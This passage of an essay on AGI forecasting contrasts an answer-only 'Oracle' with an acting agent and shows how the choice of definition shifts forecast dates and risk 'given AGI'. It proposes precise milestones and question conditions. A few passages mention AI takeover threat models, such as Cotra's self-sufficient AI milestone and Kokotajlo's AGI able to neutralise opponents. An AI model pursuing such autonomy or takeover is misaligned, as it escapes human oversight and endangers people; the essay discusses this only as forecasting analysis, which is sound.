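The capability definition can never give a later date for AGI than the agent-only definition. Suppose, as before, that the Oracle has an 80% chance of existing by the end of 2035 and the agent has a 20% chance. If the agent can only come after the Oracle, the capability definition gives 80%, which is what the first forecaster entered. If the two are independent, the chance that neither exists is 0.2 × 0.8 = 16%, so the capability definition gives 84%. The agent-only definition gives 20% in both cases.

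The effect on the median date is easiest to see if each machine has the same chance of arriving in every year. If *p* is the probability that the Oracle comes first and *m* is the median wait for the agent, the median wait for whichever comes first is

(1 − *p*) × *m*

Suppose the median for the agent is the end of 2038, 12 years after the end of 2026:

| Chance that the Oracle comes first | Median under the capability definition | Median under the agent-only definition |
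|---|---|---|
| 0% | End of 2038 | End of 2038 |
| 25% | End of 2035 | End of 2038 |
| 50% | End of 2032 | End of 2038 |
| 77% | Autumn 2029 | End of 2038 |

The third row reproduces the six-year gap between the two forecasters. The last row uses the 77% from Haifisch's question, which is about superintelligence, so it only shows how the model works and is not a forecast of AGI.

A constant yearly chance is unrealistic, and the model leaves out how an Oracle would help anyone building an agent. If engineers can always turn an Oracle into an agent within six months, the agent-only date can't be more than six months after the capability date. For the imaginary Oracle that needed only an afternoon's work, the two definitions would give almost the same forecast. They give very different forecasts if the Oracle can't be trusted with a long project, is too slow or expensive to run in a loop, or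 has owners who refuse to connect it to anything.

### Forecasts "given AGI"

Many AI forecasts are conditional on AGI having arrived and predict what happens next. The definition of AGI affects these predictions even if the arrival date doesn't matter.

Suppose the first Oracle carries a 5% risk of catastrophe and the first agent carries 25%. These figures are invented. With a 77% chance that the Oracle comes first, the risk from the first system to count as AGI under a capability definition is

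0.77 × 5% + 0.23 × 25% = 9.6%

Under an agent-only definition, the risk given AGI is 25%. Two people could agree on how dangerous each machine is and the order in which they are likely to arrive, yet report risks "given AGI" of 9.6% and 25%. If the 77% were 70%, the mean on Haifisch's question, the 9.6% would rise to 11%.

The 9.6% covers only the machine that arrives first. Most people who ask about the risk from AGI also want to include what comes afterwards, and an agent may follow the Oracle. Suppose the question covers the five years after AGI arrives, and a later agent still carries a 25% risk, all of which falls within the five years:

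| Chance that an agent follows the Oracle within five years | Risk if the Oracle comes first | Risk "given AGI" under the capability definition |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 5% | 9.6% |
| 50% | 16.9% | 18.7% |
| 100% | 28.8% | 27.9% |

In the last row, the capability definition gives a higher risk than the agent-only definition because the five years include the dangers of both machines. So a looser definition doesn't always make AGI look safer. The result depends on how many years the question covers and how soon an agent follows.

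In October 2025, 104 forecasters on a Metaculus question put the existential risk from AGI at 40% if it arrived between 2025 and 2029, and at 29% if it arrived in the 2030s. Someone who defines AGI by capability may expect it before 2030 because an Oracle would count. They would be wrong to apply the 40% to that Oracle if the forecasters were thinking of an early and poorly controlled agent.

On Metaculus in the second half of 2026, 168 forecasters gave a median chance of 1% that humans would be extinct five years after AGI. The 40% was for existential risk, which usually includes permanent disasters that people survive, and it had no five-year limit, so the two figures don't directly contradict each other. Another 28 forecasters expected 39.7% of the US population covered by the employment statistics to have jobs five years after AGI. Such a large fall in employment is much easier to believe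 if the five years start with an agent that can already do most jobs. If they start with an Oracle connected only to a screen, employers may have little time to replace anyone before the five years are over.

Mixing the definitions causes a further error. Suppose a reader wants the chance that an agent arrives by the end of 2035 and causes a catastrophe. The second forecaster's 20% chance of AGI by then, multiplied by the agent's 25% risk, gives 5%. If the reader instead multiplies the 20% by the 9.6% chance of catastrophe "given AGI" from a forecaster who counts Oracles, the result is 1.9%, less than half the right answer.

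## How can a forecasting question deal with an Oracle?

Forecasters can avoid confusing an Oracle's risk with an agent's by naming the event they mean instead of forecasting "AGI". The AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), a mathematical model of AI progress, mostly replaces the term with more exact milestones. But an Oracle connected only to a screen could never meet some of the milestones other forecasters have proposed, however good its answers were.

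### Effects on the world

Some forecasters measure what happens to the economy rather than the machine itself. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Against GDP as a metric for AI timelines and takeoff speeds* describes a common definition of "transformative AI" as software that would make the world economy grow ten times as fast if people used it wherever it was profitable. At today's growth of about 3% a year, that means about 30% a year.

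Matthew Barnett wrote a similar question about energy, Metaculus' *In what year will world energy consumption first exceed 130% of every prior year?* One advantage of measuring energy instead of output is that an AI that overpowered humanity might wreck the measured economy while using more and more energy. But the threshold is so high that energy use could grow by 15% a year, quadrupling in a decade, without ever meeting it. In December 2024 the median of 39 forecasts was August 2082, with a quarter of the probability before the end of 2040 and another quarter after early 2196.

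An Oracle could meet either milestone without acting, because neither depends on who does the work. If people used its answers to build enough cheap batteries and new factories, output and energy use would rise. But this could take a long time. Sarma and colleagues cite research on American factories, where sector-wide productivity gains came two to four decades after factories began to adopt electricity. They expect AI to spread faster, since ChatGPT reached 100 million users within two months. However, new batteries still have to be made in factories, and *Extreme GDP growth is a bad operating definition of “slow takeoff”* raises the possibility that governments will block AI's innovations in fields such as housing and medicine, so very strong tools could exist without making everybody rich.

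Even experts who imagine very capable AI don't necessarily expect explosive growth. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Forecasting the Economic Effects of AI* reports a survey, completed in February 2026, of 69 economists, 52 AI specialists, 38 accurate forecasters and 401 members of the public. In a scenario where AI surpasses people at many cognitive and physical tasks by 2030, the experts expected the US economy to grow by only about 4% a year, so a question that required 15% growth to resolve would stay open.

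Kokotajlo's main objection is that the dangers of AI could arrive before the growth. A government might hoard its best systems, or an AGI might cost $10,000 an hour, too much to replace many workers. He adds that a small group of people could do irreversible harm with an AI that isn't an agent, which would include an Oracle. He compares this to the European empires, which had conquered most of the Americas by 1700, long before world output began to grow quickly around 1850. He accepts that growth could also come first. Output and energy are therefore good milestones for forecasting output and energy, but they don't reliably show when an Oracle or an agent will arrive.

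### Work done without people

The AI Futures Project's main milestone is the "automated coder". Kokotajlo (2026) defines this in *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* as the point when an AI company would rather lay off all its human software engineers than stop using AI for software engineering. In April 2026 he moved his median forecast from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he had lowered his estimate of what an automated coder must be able to do, from software tasks that take a person three years to tasks that take one year.

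The group's mid-2026 update adds a simple way to estimate the date. Suppose AI makes engineers *u* times as fast, and *u* − 1 doubles at regular intervals. Kokotajlo's estimates were that *u* was 2, that the doubling time was 5 months and that an automated coder would correspond to a *u* of 20. The quantity *u* − 1 then has to grow from 1 to 19, which takes

5 × log₂(19) ≈ 21 months

Estimates based on AI companies' revenue and on task length gave similar dates, which AI Futures Project treats as mildly encouraging. The same people chose the inputs for all three methods, so the agreement is weaker evidence than it looks.

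Nobody can observe this milestone directly unless a company faces the choice. An Oracle would probably not meet it, because even if its advice on code were extremely valuable, a company that laid off its engineers would have nobody left to ask the questions and use the answers. A system that wrote excellent software but knew nothing about medicine or law could meet it, though few people would call it AGI.

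In the newsletter Planned Obsolescence, the AI forecaster Ajeya Cotra explains why a very useful machine can fail a test of this kind. Farm yields would probably fall by well over 90% without tractors and other machines, but they would fall by 100% without people, because the machines would sit idle. Cotra says a sector reaches "adequacy" when machines can produce any output without people. It reaches "parity" when removing the machines would do more damage than removing the people, and "supremacy" when removing the people would increase output.

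By this measure, the Oracle is like a tractor. It could be responsible for nine-tenths of a laboratory's progress and still fall short of adequacy. Adequacy is also hard to detect, because no company would hand its research to AI systems that could barely do it. Cotra's own milestone for AI research is more demanding. If the leading company fired all its technical staff, its rate of progress would have to fall by less than 25%. She calls the 25% threshold arbitrary and warns that when people expect powerful AI within a few years, a change of definition can double or triple their median estimate of the wait.

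### Length of task

The AI researcher Richard Ngo proposed a scale instead of a single threshold. A system is a "*t*-AGI" if it beats most human experts at most cognitive tasks when the experts have time *t* for each task. A one-hour AGI can diagnose patients and sit exams. A one-day AGI can negotiate business deals and run scientific experiments, and a one-month AGI can found a startup.

The task-length scale works badly for an Oracle because longer tasks involve more action. The Oracle might prove a theorem that would take a mathematician a year, but it can't spend a day negotiating a deal if it has no way to contact the other side. It could be a one-hour AGI but not a one-day AGI, then move up the scale as soon as somebody put it in a harness that let it act.

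Tasks of the same length also differ in how easy they are to check. Redwood Research's *AIs can now often do massive easy-to-verify SWE tasks* includes a forecast that by the end of 2026 AI systems would succeed half the time at some software tasks that take people years or decades. The forecast covers only tasks that are easy to verify and need few new ideas. A question about task length therefore has to specify the mix of tasks as well as their length.

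Even with a clear milestone, forecasters can disagree about how to extrapolate to it. If the length of the tasks AI can handle doubles at a steady rate, it never becomes infinite, so the AI Futures Project's forecasters expect growth to speed up at some point. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) points out that the assumption about this speed-up could move the AI Futures Model's date for an automated coder from 2028 to 2049.

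### An AI population that can survive alone

*Self-sufficient AI* (Cotra, 2026) proposes a milestone that is much harder to weaken. It requires a set of AI systems that, together with all their chips, robots and power plants, could keep making more copies of themselves indefinitely if every human suddenly died. Cotra thinks this might exist within five years and is more likely than not within ten.

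The Oracle fails this test completely. It might explain how to mine quartz, make chips and repair a power station, but it couldn't do any of these things without people. A very capable agent could fail too, if companies had left people in charge of the power stations. Cotra considers the test's dependence on deployment an advantage. She expects AI companies and their suppliers to automate everything within a couple of years of being able to, and thinks that anyone who doubts this has a real disagreement with her about the future.

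The milestone suits her purpose of forecasting whether AI could take over the world, because an AI that killed everyone before it was self-sufficient would also destroy itself. But nobody can run the test, and in Planned Obsolescence she expects an ambiguous period when a few people still work in the supply chain and it isn't clear whether the machines need them. Someone who wants to know when an Oracle will start designing batteries needs a much earlier milestone.

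### Speed of learning

In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) propose replacing AGI with a goal based on learning, which they call superhuman adaptable intelligence. Such a system can adapt to exceed humans at any task humans can do, and can also learn useful tasks that humans can't do. They measure this adaptability by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They reject fixed checklists because there are effectively unlimited skills to test.

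Their measure is close to Chollet's, but they don't call the result "general" or want human performance as the benchmark. They consider people specialists who can't see their own blind spots. Magnus Carlsen, widely regarded as the best chess player in history, plays poorly compared with a computer.

An Oracle whose abilities are fixed after training can learn only from what is in its input. If testers count that as learning, it might do very well on an unfamiliar written puzzle, but it fails if they require a lasting skill. It also fails if "any task" includes physical ones, and Goldfeder and colleagues criticise another definition for leaving out locomotion.

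The proposal doesn't give a speed at which a system qualifies, and it leaves others to define "utility", which decides which tasks outside the human range matter. A question writer would have to supply both the speed and the definition. Testers would also still need to choose tasks to measure the speed on, so the proposal shortens the list of tasks but doesn't eliminate it.

### Conditions a question can add

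A question writer who cares about both machines can ask one question about answering and another about acting. Each question needs to state the harness and budget, because software alone raised Astra's score on ARC-AGI-3 from 62.7% to 99.9%.

The AI Futures Model shows how much a preparation clause can matter. One of its milestones is an AI at least as good as top human experts at virtually all cognitive tasks. The exact definition gives the AI the resources of a large technology company and three months to prepare, after which it must be able to automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States. It must also be able to do any tenth of those jobs at once using no more than half of the country's AI computing capacity. Engineers could easily write an Oracle's harness in three months, so the Oracle might qualify, but it would fail if the definition allowed no time to prepare.

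Some cases will be hard to judge even if the question's conditions are well written, so the question needs a panel to decide them. The panel should rule on facts, such as whether a person gave the system forbidden help, and not on what "AGI" means. Its members can publish rulings on imaginary systems, including an Oracle, before forecasting opens. Samotsvety took a looser approach and told its forecasters to read its Turing-test definition "in spirit". That can work for a small group with similar views, but people disagree about how the spirit of a definition applies to an Oracle.

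The question also needs a rule for unreleased systems. Sarma and colleagues note that a capability will probably first exist inside the company that developed it, and that legal or strategic constraints may keep it there. For example, the AI Futures Project reports in a footnote that Anthropic began using its Mythos Preview model internally on 24 February 2026 and announced it on 7 April. If a deadline fell between those dates, a question about whether a system exists could resolve differently from one about whether it has been released. The easiest rule is to count unreleased systems only if an independent tester has examined them. The question will then miss secret systems, but forecasters will know that in advance.

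Forecasts can contain hidden conditions too. The AI Futures Project's forecasters now assume that AI development goes as fast as is technically feasible. If a government slows it down, nobody can fairly score the dates they forecast. A question based on those dates would therefore have to state the assumption and say how the question resolves if it fails.

### A vague question rewritten

The two forecasters in the opening case received very different scores on the question "Will AGI exist by the end of 2035?" A question writer could replace it with two questions, one about answering and one about acting. The numbers below are only one possible choice.

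**Answering: by the end of 2035, will an AI system beat experts in at least 18 of 20 fields?**

- A panel draws the 20 fields at random from a published list of 100, which includes medicine, contract law and battery chemistry.
- Specialists write 50 new questions in each field and keep them secret until the test.
- Five people with at least ten years' experience in the field answer the same questions, with an hour for each.
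- Graders who don't know who wrote each answer mark them all. The system wins a field if it scores higher than all five people.
- The system replies in text, and each answer may cost up to $100.

**Acting: by the end of 2035, will an AI system complete at least 80 of 100 month-long projects?**

- The panel draws the projects from the same fields. Each takes a skilled professional about a month and needs only a computer.
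- The system runs in a published harness with a browser, email, a command line and file storage. Nobody may change the harness after the draw.
- People may reply to the system's emails as clients or colleagues would, but may not prompt it, correct it or choose its actions.
- Each project may take up to a month and cost no more than the professional's pay.
- Graders decide whether a reasonable client would accept the result.

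An independent tester runs the test for each question, and unreleased systems are eligible. A developer may enter each test once a year. If no system has passed by the deadline and no test took place in 2035, the panel annuls the question. Forecasters also estimate the chance that the acting question resolves "yes" if the answering question does.

The table shows how the questions resolve if each system is the best one that anyone has tested by the deadline:

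| System | Answering | Acting |
|---|---|---|
| Oracle connected only to a screen | Yes | No, because it can't send an email or run a program |
| The same Oracle in the published harness | Yes | Yes, if it completes 80 projects within the limits |
| Agent that manages projects well but knows less than the best experts | No | Yes |

The middle row depends on how many of the Oracle's errors the harness catches before they do harm. If it catches 90%, the Oracle from the earlier 100-step calculation completes about 82% of projects and has roughly a three-in-four chance of passing the test. If it catches only half, the Oracle will almost certainly fail the test.

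The limit of one attempt a year reduces the chance of passing by luck. A system that completes 74% of projects on average has about a 10% chance of reaching 80 in a single test. If its developer could take the test ten times, with new projects each time, the chance of at least one pass would be about two in three.

The two forecasters from the opening case no longer disagree, since both enter 80% for answering and 20% for acting. If the agent can only come after the Oracle, their forecasts imply a 0.2 / 0.8 = 25% chance of "yes" on acting given "yes" on answering. If the Oracle arrives and the agent doesn't, each forecaster gets a Brier score of 0.04 on each question, whereas one of them would have scored 0.64 on the vague question.

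If the Oracle's owners never let a tester connect it to the harness, the acting question resolves "no" even though the model might have passed. That is the right result only for someone who wants to know what a system has demonstrated, rather than what it could have done.

### What precision costs

The rewritten questions are easier to settle than the original, but they no longer cover the same things. The acting test excludes physical work, so it leaves out the laboratory half of the battery project. The answering test favours questions that graders can mark soon afterwards, but an Oracle's most valuable answer might be a research proposal that takes ten years to check. The cost limit excludes Kokotajlo's AGI at $10,000 an hour, which he thought could still be clever enough to neutralise its opponents.

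Random draws make it harder for developers to train for the test, which reduces one of the two errors that checklists cause. They don't reduce the other, because a system could transform medicine and still fail the answering question after losing to a lawyer, a chemist and a historian in three of the 20 fields.

Kokotajlo prefers to start with a definition that captures what matters and do the hard work of making it precise afterwards. That is good advice for a researcher choosing what to study, but a forecasting website has to publish the conditions before anyone makes a forecast. Cotra suggests describing in detail the consequences that made someone want a forecast, since phrases such as "virtually all cognitive tasks" mean very different things to different people. A question writer can put that description above the conditions so that readers can see how much the two differ.

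A precise measurement doesn't help much if the starting event is vague. Metaculus' *Five years after AGI, what will be humanity’s energy consumption?* (2024) asks for a quantity that statisticians can measure, but forecasters who count an Oracle as AGI may start the five years long before those who don't. In February 2025, the middle half of the probability covered a sevenfold range. The combined forecast doesn't show how much of that range came from the definition.

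More questions also mean fewer forecasts for each. Only 19 people had answered that one, compared with about 1,900 for Barnett's question on general AI in 2026. A pair of long, careful questions might attract a few dozen people, and the median forecast would depend heavily on who happened to take part.
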